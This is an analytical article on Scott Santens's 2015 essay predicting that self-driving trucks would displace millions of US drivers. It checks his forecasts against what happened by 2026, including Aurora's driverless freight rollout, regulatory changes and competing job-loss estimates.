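# Scott Santens's 2015 essay on self-driving trucks and basic income

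## What the essay argues

*Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck*, an essay by the American writer Scott Santens, describes what automated freight would do to truck drivers in the United States and to the towns where they stop. It ends by calling for a basic income. Santens published the essay on Medium on 14 May 2015, according to the Basic Income Earth Network. The news site The Daily Dot reprinted it the same year.

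BIEN's *About basic income* defines a basic income as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no requirement to work. One-off grants, vouchers and payments to households do not qualify. Neither the definition nor Santens specifies how large the payment should be, who funds it or which existing benefits it might replace.

When he wrote the essay, Santens was a blogger in New Orleans who moderated Reddit's basic income forum and had advocated the policy since 2013. Since 2015, supporters have paid him a basic income through the crowdfunding site Patreon. He now heads the Income To Support All Foundation.

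Santens got the idea in late 2014, while driving with his partner from New Orleans to Orlando. As they passed one town after another, they began to talk about what self-driving vehicles would do to truckers and to the local economies that depend on truckers' pay. In May 2015, news of a self-driving truck in Nevada gave him an occasion to write about it.

### The truck in Nevada

On 5 May 2015, at Las Vegas Motor Speedway, Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, fixed a licence plate to the Freightliner Inspiration and rode along on its first trip in automated mode. The heavy truck, one of two in existence, came from the American arm of the German manufacturer Daimler. That date appears in Autoblog's *Freightliner Inspiration* (2015), which prints Daimler's American press releases in full, and in Pierceall's Associated Press report, *Daimler's self-driving big rig makes big entrance in Nevada*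 (2015). Santens wrote 6 May, the date on the parent company's announcement, Daimler Trucks' *World premiere on US highway* (2015).

Daimler's system, Highway Pilot, combined a front radar with a stereo camera. On the highway it kept the truck in its lane, at a legal speed and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but it did not overtake. Alex Davies, a Wired editor who rode in the truck, described the limits in a public radio interview included in GBH's *Coming Soon to a Highway Near You* (2015). At the right exit, or in bad weather, the truck beeped for the driver to take over, and if nobody responded it slowed to a stop. The driver handled all exits, local roads and loading docks. *The first self-driving vehicle you see may have 18 wheels* (Pierceall, 2015) quotes a Daimler engineer as saying, "We need an attentive driver." The ban on texting and napping at the wheel still applied.

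Much of the essay depends on a distinction that Santens does not draw, between self-driving and driverless trucks. In a self-driving truck, software does the driving, whether or not a person is on board to take over. A driverless truck is a self-driving truck that runs on public roads without relying on a person in the cab. It may still carry an observer, an employee who rides along but does not have to drive. Engineers mark roughly the same boundary with numbered levels of automation. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) printed a chart from SAE International, a standards body, in which a Level 3 system can require the person in the driver's seat to take over and a Level 4 system never does.

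Daimler placed the Inspiration at Level 3 on the US road safety agency's similar scale, and its head of sales said it was "not a driverless truck". In the autumn of 2026, some trucks on Texas roads ran with no backup driver, according to Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*. The developer Kodiak still kept an employee in the cab between Dallas and Houston who could take control, but planned to remove that person by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

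Santens's argument depends on driverless trucks, but the self-driving truck in Nevada still had a driver. A company saves no wages on a truck that keeps its driver. Ted Scott, director of engineering at the trucking companies' trade body, made this point to Pierceall at the time, questioning what a company would gain by paying for the technology on top of the driver's salary.

Santens argues that driverless travel must be closer on freeways than in cities. He asks how much closer, answers that it has "already happened", offers the Nevada truck as proof and declares that self-driving trucks are "the present". In about three sentences, he shifts between trucks that need no driver and a truck that has one. He knew about the driver, and he also reported that Daimler expected a decade of testing, over more than a million miles, before it would judge the trucks fit for adoption. Daimler Trucks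 was taking no orders in 2015 and hoped to offer Highway Pilot in series-produced vehicles from the mid-2020s.

Santens had some grounds for treating the Inspiration as a first step. Davies had written in Wired that the eventual goal was to do without human drivers, at least on highways, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Very First Self-Driving Semi Truck Has Hit the Road* repeated the remark. On the radio, though, Davies said he saw no threat to drivers' careers for the time being, because without a driver this truck would keep going down the highway and be useless.

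### Five links

Santens argues that self-driving technology exists and will be used in trucks before cars. He predicts that 3.5 million drivers will lose their work and that the towns that serve them will shrink. People will then need income that does not come from work, he argues.

Santens bases his case for the technology on the Inspiration and Google's self-driving cars. The cars had covered 1.7 million miles with 11 accidents, all of which he blames on humans. He does not mention that only about 1 million of those miles were autonomous and that people drove the rest, as Enterprise IoT Insights' *Google self-driving cars cover 1.7M miles, 11 accidents* (2015) noted. Silicon Republic's *Google self-driving car only involved in 11 minor accidents* quotes the head of the programme, Chris Urmson, as saying that safety drivers had sat behind the wheel.

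Santens is also encouraged that Daimler's truck used ordinary hardware, with radar and cameras but not the laser sensors on Google's cars. He expects self-driving trucks to kill far fewer people, "if any", because machines do not tire, drink or look at phones. He cites figures from Davies that crashes involving large trucks killed nearly 4,000 people in the United States in 2012, and that driver error caused about 90% of those crashes.

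Santens expects self-driving trucks to come before self-driving cars, partly because a truck could disrupt the industry by driving itself only from city to city, even if it couldn't find its way from a warehouse to a shop door. Daimler's Wolfgang Bernhard gave Pierceall the same reason, noting that freeways have no intersections, red lights or pedestrians. Trucks also come first because companies own nearly all of them, and a company that buys self-driving ones would pay no drivers' wages or health insurance and would lose no hours to rest stops. Competition would then force companies to adopt them faster. Santens quotes Travis Kalanick, who then ran the ride-hailing company Uber, on how much cheaper a ride becomes without a paid driver in the car.

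Santens thinks some of these savings are available now through platooning, in which trucks are linked wirelessly so that those behind follow the first one closely. In his version, only the lead truck has a human driver. He writes that two linked trucks save 7% on fuel, and that if pairs became the norm, half of all truckers could lose their jobs immediately.

His dates come from forecasts about cars. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected complete autonomous capability by 2022 and massive market penetration by 2026. The reprint of Santens's essay has four more forecasts:

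- Nissan expected the first autonomous features to reach its vehicles in 2020.
- ABI Research expected half of new vehicles in North America to have driverless capability by 2032.
- IHS Automotive expected nearly 54 million self-driving cars in use worldwide by 2035.
- Navigant Research expected autonomous vehicles to make up 75% of light-vehicle sales by 2035.

From the forecasts he lists, Santens concludes that massive disruption will begin sometime between 2020 and 2030. None of these forecasts concerns freight, so he infers that self-driving trucks must arrive before self-driving cars. The only real barrier he sees is legal, since just a few states then allowed self-driving vehicles, and he cites Google's Sergey Brin, who estimated that national approval could come as soon as 2017.

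For the third link, jobs, Santens uses the essay's best-known exhibit, an NPR map of the most common job in each state in 2014. "Truck driver" is the most common job in most states. Overdrive's *Where driving jobs have arisen since 1978* counted 29, up from nine in 1978 but down from a peak of 40 in 2000. NPR drew the map from census data and explained its method in a text reproduced in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Map* (2015). NPR left out two catch-all groups, managers and salespeople "not elsewhere classified", as too vague to be meaningful. It also warned that the census groups all truck and delivery drivers together but divides other work more finely, counting primary and secondary school teachers separately, for instance. Santens doesn't mention these notes, which affect how much the map can prove, and says the economy's dependence on truck drivers is clear at a glance.

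Santens cares as much about who the drivers are as about how many there are. Trucking pays about $40,000 a year, which is more than what 46% of tax filers earn, and requires no college degree. He calls it just about the last job in the country with both features, so a driver who loses it has no comparable job to move to.

The fourth link is the drivers' spending. Restaurants and motels exist to serve truckers, who stop to eat, drink and sleep. The waitress and the motel maid spend their own pay in the same town, which supports more jobs there. Santens doesn't estimate how many more local jobs one job-holder's spending supports, a number economists call the local multiplier.

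Santens uses the history of Route 66 as evidence. When interstate highways replaced it, traffic bypassed the towns along the old road, and some of them, such as Glenrio in Texas, emptied. He expects driverless trucks, and cars with sleeping passengers, to bypass today's towns in the same way, but with worse results, because no new highway will open for businesses to move to. These towns have already lost factories to cheaper labour abroad and shops to Walmart and Amazon.

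The essay's arithmetic for these two links is loose. Santens adds 3.5 million drivers to 5.2 million people who work in trucking but do not drive, and gets 8.7 million. He credits the figures to the drivers' side of the industry, an "American Trucker Association", but they match those of the companies' trade body. A later brochure by American Trucking Associations (2020) gives more than 3.5 million drivers and over 8.7 million people in all parts of the industry, so the 5.2 million probably came from subtracting the first figure from the second. In the essay's next paragraph, Santens writes "these 8.2 million people", apparently a slip for 8.7 million.

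Santens then adds the people who serve truckers, and those who serve them in turn, to reach "well over 10 million" workers and their families whose incomes depend entirely or partly on truck drivers. He shows no calculation for this last step. The total counts people exposed to the change, not jobs lost. When he discusses unemployment itself, he cites over 3 million truckers and an unspecified "millions more" in service work.

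Santens then extends his argument from trucking to work in general. He writes that human labour is becoming unnecessary and even uneconomic compared with machine labour, yet people still need money to buy what the machines make. The money companies save on wages stays with the owners of capital or goes, in smaller amounts, to workers in worse jobs. If nothing replaces the lost purchasing power, he expects either the economy to seize up for lack of customers or people to turn against the technology, as some workers once smashed the machines that replaced them. He proposes paying everyone a basic income, which he calls a technological dividend.

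This link does not strictly depend on trucks. A reader could accept it but doubt the timetable, or accept that drivers will lose their jobs but prefer another remedy, such as retraining or unemployment insurance. Santens does not discuss alternatives to basic income.

### Firm predictions and hedges

Santens is most certain that truckers will be replaced. He calls this "inevitable", a question of when, not if, and says no one can avoid it because "capitalism itself has the wheel now". He is nearly as certain about the timing. Near the end he writes, without any qualifier, that the roads will be full of machine drivers instead of human ones in a decade, which means by about 2025.

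Elsewhere he is more careful. He describes the 10 million people as "potentially" affected, and he calls the forecasts "educated guesswork" and Morgan Stanley's only one of many estimates. He says half of all truckers would lose their jobs if two-truck convoys became the norm, but he does not predict that they will. He also says the outlook for drivers was great for "at least the next five years", since the industry expected 21% more driving jobs by 2020 and a shortage of over 100,000 drivers. That fits awkwardly with his later claim that self-driving trucks can hit the economy "at any time". The Daily Dot's reprint lacks that sentence and ends the passage with Brin's estimate.

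Santens supports self-driving trucks, despite his warnings of cliffs and ghost towns. He praises Nevada and Daimler for not obstructing technology, looks forward to safer roads, and holds that the purpose of technology is to free people to do what they want. He worries that people will lose their pay, but argues that if they had an income without a job, they could welcome losing the job and would only have to decide what to do with their time.

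## When trucks would drive themselves, and what happened

Most of the dates that Santens gave or borrowed have now passed.

| Claim in the essay | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas drive from San Francisco to Seattle with the driver doing nothing (Elon Musk) | June 2015 | Tesla released its Autopilot in October 2015 and told drivers to stay ready to steer |
| National approval of autonomous vehicles (Sergey Brin) | Perhaps 2017 | No national law; federal rules for driverless trucks still at the planning stage |
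| Complete autonomous capability in cars (Morgan Stanley) | 2022 | In 2022, driverless taxis served parts of a few cities; private cars still needed drivers |
| Massive market penetration of self-driving cars (Morgan Stanley) | 2026 | Driverless taxis serve more cities, but people still drive nearly all cars |
| Massive disruption begins | 2020–2030, perhaps 2025 | One company began driverless freight on one Texas route in April 2025 |
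| Roads full of machine drivers | About 2025 | That company, Aurora, had ten driverless trucks in December 2025 |
| Two-truck platoons with one driver could halve the number of truckers | At once | Daimler gave up on platooning in 2019, and the best-known US start-up in the field closed in 2021 |

### Ten years of attempts

Former Google engineers founded Otto, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. It made the first well-known attempt to go beyond Daimler's Inspiration, and Uber bought it within months. That October, an Otto truck hauled beer 120 miles along a Colorado interstate while its driver sat in the sleeper berth. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber over trade secrets in 2017. They settled in February 2018, and Uber closed the truck programme that July.

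Starsky Robotics planned to have software drive its trucks on highways and remote operators drive them on local streets. In 2019 it ran a truck with nobody aboard for about nine miles on a Florida toll road. The company closed the next year. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote afterwards that machine learning had improved quickly at handling common situations, then more and more slowly at handling rare ones.

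In December 2021, TuSimple ran a truck 80 miles at night in Arizona with nobody in the cab. It left the US market two years later. Embark, which investors valued at about $5 billion when it went public in 2021, sold for $71 million in 2023. In July 2023, Waymo shelved most of its trucking work to concentrate on taxis. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects.

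In January 2019, Daimler announced that it was abandoning the idea behind the Inspiration, a truck that drives itself but keeps a driver on call, because such trucks offered buyers too little for the money. Ted Scott had raised the same objection in 2015. Daimler turned to driverless trucks instead and later set 2027 as its target for bringing them to market.

In the same announcement, Daimler gave up on platooning, which Santens had presented as the quickest way to cut drivers, with "no real technical obstacles". Daimler had tested platoons on American highways and found that they saved less fuel than expected. When other vehicles cut in, the trucks separated and then burned fuel catching up. Peloton Technology, the Californian start-up that had done most to promote platooning, closed in 2021.

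Santens's version of platooning also differed from what companies were testing. In Peloton's system, the radio link controlled the following truck's accelerator and brakes, but a driver in that truck still steered. Peloton worked on removing that driver but never sold a driverless version. If a car pulls into the gap, a tyre bursts or the link fails, a driverless following truck must be able to drive itself, at least until it can stop safely. Platooning could therefore save wages only if companies had already solved much of the self-driving problem it was supposed to avoid.

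### Aurora's rollout

The company that got driverless freight onto the highway was Aurora, under its co-founder Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's car programme.

Aurora repeatedly postponed its freight service. In 2021 it planned to start in late 2023. In its third-quarter results for 2022, it gave the end of 2024 as the date (Aurora, 2022), and a year later it said that launch was on schedule (Aurora, 2023). In October 2024 it postponed the launch again, to April 2025.

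This time Aurora kept to its date, and at the end of April 2025 one of its trucks began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within about three weeks there was an observer in the seat, at the request of Paccar, which built the trucks and was concerned that they contained prototype parts. Aurora said that safe operation did not require an observer, but it agreed and paid a person to ride in each truck, though the trucks still counted as driverless.

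The routes grew faster than the fleet. Six months after the launch, Aurora opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth west to El Paso. It then extended the route to Phoenix, and Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) notes that a human driver cannot legally cover the full 1,000 miles in one shift. Federal rules allow 11 hours of driving before a long rest. Santens had predicted that self-driving trucks would have this advantage. Another route links Dallas with Laredo, on the Mexican border, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese blogger 铅笔如有神助 in *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (2026).

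Aurora had five trucks running in October 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025), and ten in December. It reduced the fleet early in 2026 to free trucks for testing new routes and to prepare for its next model. Its total driverless mileage passed 100,000 in the autumn of 2025 and 250,000 in January 2026, and reached 440,000 by June, according to Paxton. A full-time long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so in its first 14 months the service covered about as many miles as four drivers would have.

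The next model was meant to run without the observer. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) promised it for the second quarter of 2026, on trucks from the manufacturer International, and it arrived slightly late, on 23 July. The engineering firm Roush fits Aurora's equipment to the trucks and aims to reach an annual rate of 1,000 trucks by the end of the year, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) spoke of putting "hundreds of driverless trucks on the road this year". Its letter of early 2026 gave a more exact goal of over 200 in operation at the end of the year, 20 times as many as in December 2025.

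Aurora's largest planned customer is Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier that intends to add 500 Aurora-equipped trucks in 2027 and 2028. Their agreement is a memorandum of understanding from April 2026, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. The article gives Aurora's second-quarter revenue as $2 million and its net loss as $270 million.

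According to the same article, Aurora plans to let carriers buy self-driving trucks and subscribe to the driving software for at least $0.85 a mile, whereas Santens expected a company to pay only for upkeep after buying the trucks. The American Transportation Research Institute put drivers' wages and benefits at a little under a dollar a mile in 2023. At those prices, most of what a carrier saves on the driver would go to Aurora, and the carrier's main gain would come from running the truck while a human driver would be asleep.

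By October 2026, Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150% above its late-2026 level, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). The same article reports that the Swedish manufacturer Volvo and its partners had launched their own service in Texas.

Kodiak instead began commercial driverless work in January 2025 on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of west Texas, where trucks meet little other traffic. Its highway trucks still carried an employee in the cab, but in September 2026 the company said its safety case for driverless long-haul freight was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, backed by tests and simulations, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use.

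### Why highways were hard

The essay's early dates depend on Santens's claims that highways are easier for software to handle than city streets and that the only real barrier was legal.

Many people in the industry shared his view of highways. An opinion piece in the trade magazine CCJ, *Self-driving trucks will be traveling highways soon*, argues that a truck on a highway only has to merge, keep its speed, change lanes, watch the cars around it and exit. The argument is sound for an ordinary mile of interstate in good weather, and Daimler's 2015 truck could already handle many such miles.

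Santens's own evidence was weaker. He quoted Urmson as saying that other drivers had hit Google's cars eight times in the city, over many fewer miles than on freeways, and concluded that cities were more dangerous. But that figure doesn't measure severity, so a bump at a traffic light counts as much as a truck hitting stopped cars at 65 miles an hour.

Speed changes how far ahead the software must see. A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before it reacts plus the distance it needs to brake:

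stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

Suppose a loaded truck reacts in one second and brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. It needs about 25 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour, and about 123 metres from 65, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If rain halves the braking rate, stopping from 65 takes more than 200 metres. The software must therefore recognise a tyre carcass or an unlit stalled car from that distance, at night as well as by day. Aurora's trucks carry laser sensors, which Daimler's 2015 truck did without, largely to see that far.

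A self-driving taxi that can't handle a situation on a city street can usually stop where it is, which causes a traffic jam. On an interstate, stopping in the lane can itself cause a fatal crash, and a fully loaded truck, at up to 80,000 pounds, weighs 20 to 30 times as much as a car. A TuSimple truck came close to a fatal crash in April 2022, when it suddenly turned left on an interstate in Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver was aboard, and nobody was hurt. According to an internal report that The Wall Street Journal obtained, the software had carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old.

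Failures like this are rare, so proving a truck is free of them takes an enormous amount of driving. Large trucks covered roughly 270 billion miles in the United States in 2012, and crashes involving them killed the nearly 4,000 people Santens mentions, or about one person for every 67 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its trucks do no worse, a company would have to drive about 200 million miles without a death, and Aurora had driven 440,000. Companies therefore rely on safety cases and approve their trucks for one route and one set of conditions at a time. In late 2025 Aurora had not finished validating its trucks for rain and heavy wind, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*, and expected to do so with a software release in January 2026.

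The truck itself also had to change. When power steering or an electronic brake control fails in an ordinary truck, the driver brings it to the shoulder. A driverless truck needs a second steering system, a second set of brake controls and a second power supply, each able to take over immediately. A software company cannot easily add these later, so it has to wait for manufacturers to design and test them. This gives manufacturers a lot of influence over when trucks can run without a driver. Aurora considered its software ready but still had to put someone back in the seat because of Paccar's prototype parts.

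Driverless taxis came to city streets before freeways, the reverse of the order Santens expected. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public on Phoenix city streets in 2020 but did not offer the public freeway rides until late 2025. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

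### What the law did and did not hold up

Texas is the best test of the claim that only the law was keeping driverless trucks off the road. In 2017, the year Brin had named, the state passed a law allowing vehicles to drive on its roads with no human aboard and barring cities from adding their own rules. Texas also has long, straight interstates, heavy freight traffic and little snow, and most of the industry moved there. The first driverless freight service still did not start until eight years after the law passed.

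One federal rule did get in the way. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver must set out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes, some of them 100 feet or more from the truck. A truck with nobody aboard cannot do that. In 2023 Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, to let them use flashing lights on the cab instead. FMCSA (2024) refused in December 2024, four months before Aurora's launch. The companies had not supplied enough data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*.

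The agency then changed course. FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025) granted a three-month waiver from 10 October 2025, renewable if Aurora kept to its terms. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) invited comments in April 2026 on a five-year exemption, which the agency granted from 7 October 2026. Other companies with equivalent trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet its conditions.

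*U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) lists the conditions for using beacons instead of triangles. The amber lights must flash forwards and backwards, have a backup power supply and come on within five minutes. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and operators must report certain crashes within five days. Developers welcomed the decision, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, had objected that Aurora's tests covered too narrow a range of weather, light and roads. Other groups pointed out that a curve, a hill or the truck's own trailer could hide the lights. The agency answered that the lights were at least as safe as triangles and spared people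 from walking into traffic to place them.

This was a legal barrier, as Santens had predicted, but removing it depended on a technical question. Before changing the rule, regulators wanted test results on whether drivers approaching a stopped truck notice lights on its cab as reliably as triangles on the road.

In California, the law did delay self-driving trucks. The state did not allow companies to test autonomous vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds on public roads, which ruled out every heavy truck. Its Department of Motor Vehicles lifted that ban on 28 April 2026 and gave the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August. Days before the permits, the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued to have the new rules repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). The union argues that the department skipped a legally required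 study of the economic effects and gave too little weight to the safety of other road users. For now, every test truck must have a safety driver behind the wheel.

National approval has not come, though Brin thought it possible by 2017. In September 2026 the Transportation Department published a strategy outlining plans for driverless-truck regulations, federal safety standards and interstate freight corridors (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). Until those rules exist, a company that wants to send driverless trucks across the country has to meet the requirements of each state along the route.

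### A defence of the dates

The essay's timing is defensible. Santens put the start of the disruption between 2020 and 2030 and named 2025 as a possible year, and driverless freight began in April 2025. It began much as he described, on highways between cities, in company-owned trucks that don't have to stop for a driver to sleep. He was closer to the truth than people who dismissed the idea as science fiction. The period he gave also has four more years to run, and Aurora expects to have tens of thousands of its trucks on American roads in the "near future".

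But Santens predicted more than a start. He wrote that the roads would be full of machine drivers within a decade, and at the end of that decade Aurora had ten trucks. He also based the 2025 date on three mistaken premises: car forecasts that were too early, a rule that trucks would come before cars, and a belief that only the law stood in the way, which experience in Texas disproved. Ten years was long enough for his forecast of a start to hold despite these errors.

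Whether self-driving trucks disrupt trucking by the end of 2030 depends on manufacturing. If Aurora meets its target of 200 trucks this year and Roush then builds 1,000 a year, Aurora would have about 4,200 by that date, or one for about every 830 of the 3.5 million drivers Santens counted. Aurora and its rivals would have to build trucks many times faster to cause that disruption in time.

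## How many jobs and towns depend on truck drivers

Many of Santens's 3.5 million drivers do work that a driverless highway truck could not do. In *Truck-Driving Jobs*, Gittleman and Monaco (2020), who both worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts American jobs, gave three reasons to doubt that millions of drivers would soon lose their work. They argued that commentators misread the official job categories and that drivers do much besides driving. They also pointed out that long-haul freight between distant cities is the easiest to automate, while most drivers work in local and regional short-haul.

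### Counting the drivers

Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs* traces the usual figure of 3 million or more truck drivers to a category called "driver/sales workers and truck drivers". About 3 million people were in that category in 2016, but only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, which are tractor-trailers and other trucks of at least 26,000 pounds. The rest drove delivery vans and light trucks, or sold goods from their vehicles along a route.

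Santens combined the headcount of a broad group of drivers with the pay of a narrower, better-paid one. His figure of 3.5 million truck drivers, which he took from the trucking companies' trade body, is almost the same as the total for heavy-truck and light-truck drivers together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth* lists 2.2 million of the former and 1.1 million of the latter in 2023. His pay figure of about $40,000 fits only the heavy-truck drivers, whose median pay was $40,260 in the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015*.

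His map of the most common job in each state has the same flaw, because NPR treated all truck and delivery drivers as one occupation. In national figures for 2023, heavy- and light-truck drivers together slightly outnumbered registered nurses, but heavy-truck drivers alone ranked behind nurses, fast-food workers, home health aides and at least four other occupations. NPR used state census data, so its rankings differ in detail, but splitting the category would have removed truck drivers' lead wherever it was narrow.

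The count of 8.7 million "trucking-related jobs" is even looser. Trucking companies employed 1.47 million people in all roles in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*. More than half of heavy-truck drivers work for other businesses, such as wholesalers and builders, or for themselves. The trade body's total must therefore include millions of people at companies whose main business isn't trucking, and many of them would still have work if the trucks drove themselves.

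Santens also called trucking just about the last well-paid job open to people without a college education. The Richmond Fed describes a 2015 ranking in which economists at three other regional Federal Reserve banks compared occupations that paid at least the national median and did not require a bachelor's degree. Nursing had the most jobs, and heavy-truck driving came fifth. Drivers therefore had alternatives, though nursing takes years of training. The ranking covered only the 100 largest metropolitan areas, so it left out the small towns Santens was worried about.

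### Which drivers are exposed

No official survey separates long-haul drivers from short-haul ones, so Gittleman and Monaco (2019), in *Automation Isn’t About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, estimated the split from a 2002 government survey of vehicles. About a quarter of heavy trucks worked on hauls of 201 miles or more, which they translated into about 450,000 long-haul drivers. The estimate assumes that haul lengths had not changed since 2002 and that a long-haul truck has as many drivers as a local one.

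They also listed the work drivers do besides driving, which includes checking the vehicle, inspecting and securing the cargo, keeping logs, following safety procedures and dealing with customers. In a BLS survey of job requirements, 42% of tractor-trailer jobs required heavy strength, mainly for loading and unloading. Sensors can detect a soft tyre or a shifted load, but a person still has to fix it.

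These tasks protect local drivers more than long-haul ones. Drivers who haul full trailers for large carriers seldom load or unload, and they usually call for help when a truck breaks down. A company may still need a person to check a trailer before it leaves, but that person does not have to travel with it.

Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who studies truckers, arrived at a lower figure of 294,000 jobs in *Driverless?* (2018). He interviewed developers, carriers and drivers and compared six ways of using the technology. In some, a driver led a platoon of trucks or slept in the back while the truck drove itself. In others, remote operators handled local streets, or trucks drove themselves from one warehouse to another.

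The version he thought most likely relies on transfer hubs, which are yards near a highway where trailers switch trucks. A local driver brings a loaded trailer to a hub at the edge of the city. A driverless truck hauls it along the interstate to a second hub, where another local driver picks it up for delivery.

Viscelli then looked for companies that could profit from this arrangement because they had large fleets, long highway routes and drivers who did little besides drive. He estimated the number of drivers by dividing the companies' revenue by their revenue per driver. The biggest carriers of ordinary dry freight took in $30.5 billion, or about $174,000 per driver, which implies 175,000 drivers. Refrigerated freight added 36,000. The other 83,000 drove between terminals for parcel companies and for carriers that combine several customers' shipments in one trailer.

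Viscelli's method leaves out the smallest carriers, but he expected smaller fleets to struggle against driverless competitors. Their drivers' jobs are also at risk, so the true number could be well above 294,000.

In 2017, the Center for Global Policy Solutions, an American think tank, published a much larger estimate of more than 4 million jobs lost. The estimate assumed a rapid transition and counted delivery, bus and taxi drivers as well as heavy-truck drivers, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Self-Driving Trucks Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs* (2018). According to a trade-magazine article excerpted by Global Policy Solutions, a loss on this scale would eliminate 97.5% of driving jobs and leave fewer than 80,000 truck drivers in the country. For that to happen, software would have to handle almost every street as well as the highways.

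Within long-haul freight, however, driverless trucks could affect nearly all of drivers' hours. The federal Commodity Flow Survey of 2017 recorded nearly 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles. Mapping software can divide each route into highways, where speeds average at least 50 miles an hour, and slower local roads. Highways account for 94% of the drivers' hours. Driverless trucks confined to the southern states where companies were testing them would affect only 10% of the hours, but trucks that also ran nationwide in spring and summer would affect more than half. These hours include the ten-hour rests that drivers must take on long trips, so the highway share of driving time is somewhat lower.

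| Estimate | Work covered | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Policy Solutions | Truck, delivery, bus and taxi driving | Rapid switch to vehicles that need no driver anywhere | Over 4 million jobs lost |
| Gittleman and Monaco | Heavy trucks on hauls of 201 miles or more | Software drives highways, people drive locally | About 450,000 drivers exposed |
| Viscelli | Long-distance driving for large fleets | Transfer hubs near highways | 294,000 jobs at risk, with new local jobs |
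| Federal shipment data, 2017 | Truck shipments over 150 miles | Transfer hubs, from southern states only to everywhere in all weather | 10% to 94% of drivers' hours affected |

The lower job estimates are compatible with the 94% figure. Gittleman and Monaco, like Viscelli, show that long-haul drivers are a minority of truck drivers, and the shipment data show that this minority might lose most of its work.

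Based on the shipment figures, new local jobs would replace very little of the lost highway work, although developers often say they will make up for it. Local roads take up only 6% of drivers' hours in those figures. If cheaper freight raised demand by half, local driving would grow to 9% of the original total hours.

Viscelli was more optimistic about the number of jobs. He thought new local jobs might exceed the losses, but he included delivery jobs for online shops, many of which would appear with or without driverless trucks. He was pessimistic about the quality of the new jobs. Local pickup and delivery drivers earned about $35,600 a year, compared with $46,600 to $69,200 for the long-distance drivers at risk. He expected drivers serving the hubs to work under conditions like those at seaports, where many drivers are contractors who wait for hours without pay. Santens's fear that displaced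 workers would end up in worse jobs has better support than his count of displaced workers.

The speed of automation would determine how many drivers are laid off. In *Evaluating the impact of automation in long-haul trucking using USAGE-Hwy*, Taylor and Waschik simulated the conversion of the long-haul fleet between 2021 and 2050 at a fast, medium or slow pace. A related report, *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, projects that employment would fall by 20–25% at carriers that haul for others and by 4–5% in companies' own fleets. Large truckload carriers lose and replace drivers so quickly that they could shrink without many layoffs. But drivers who quit one carrier often join another, which would become harder if all carriers stopped hiring.

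### Jobs and pay since 2015

The number of heavy-truck drivers on payrolls rose 23% in the ten years after the essay, from 1.68 million in May 2015 to 2.06 million in May 2025. The 2025 figure comes from BLS data republished in OfficeBlues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*. Median pay rose 46%, to $58,640, while consumer prices rose about 35%, so the typical driver's buying power grew roughly 8%.

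Santens gave no starting year for the 21% growth in driving jobs that the industry expected by 2020, but the number matches a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection for 2010 to 2020. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* counted 1.51 million truck drivers, and employment had grown 11% from that level by the time he wrote. About half of the growth he presented as still to come had therefore probably happened already. Employment did eventually rise 21% from its 2015 level, but this took closer to ten years than five.

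Since then the freight market has weakened. Trucking companies cut about 26,000 jobs of all kinds during 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Job growth in truck transportation remains muted*, and employment has barely moved in 2026. FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs up year over year for first time since 2023* mentions bankruptcies and layoffs. Aurora had only ten driverless trucks at the end of 2025, far too few to explain the cuts. For the same reason, the earlier growth is weak evidence of what would happen with thousands of them.

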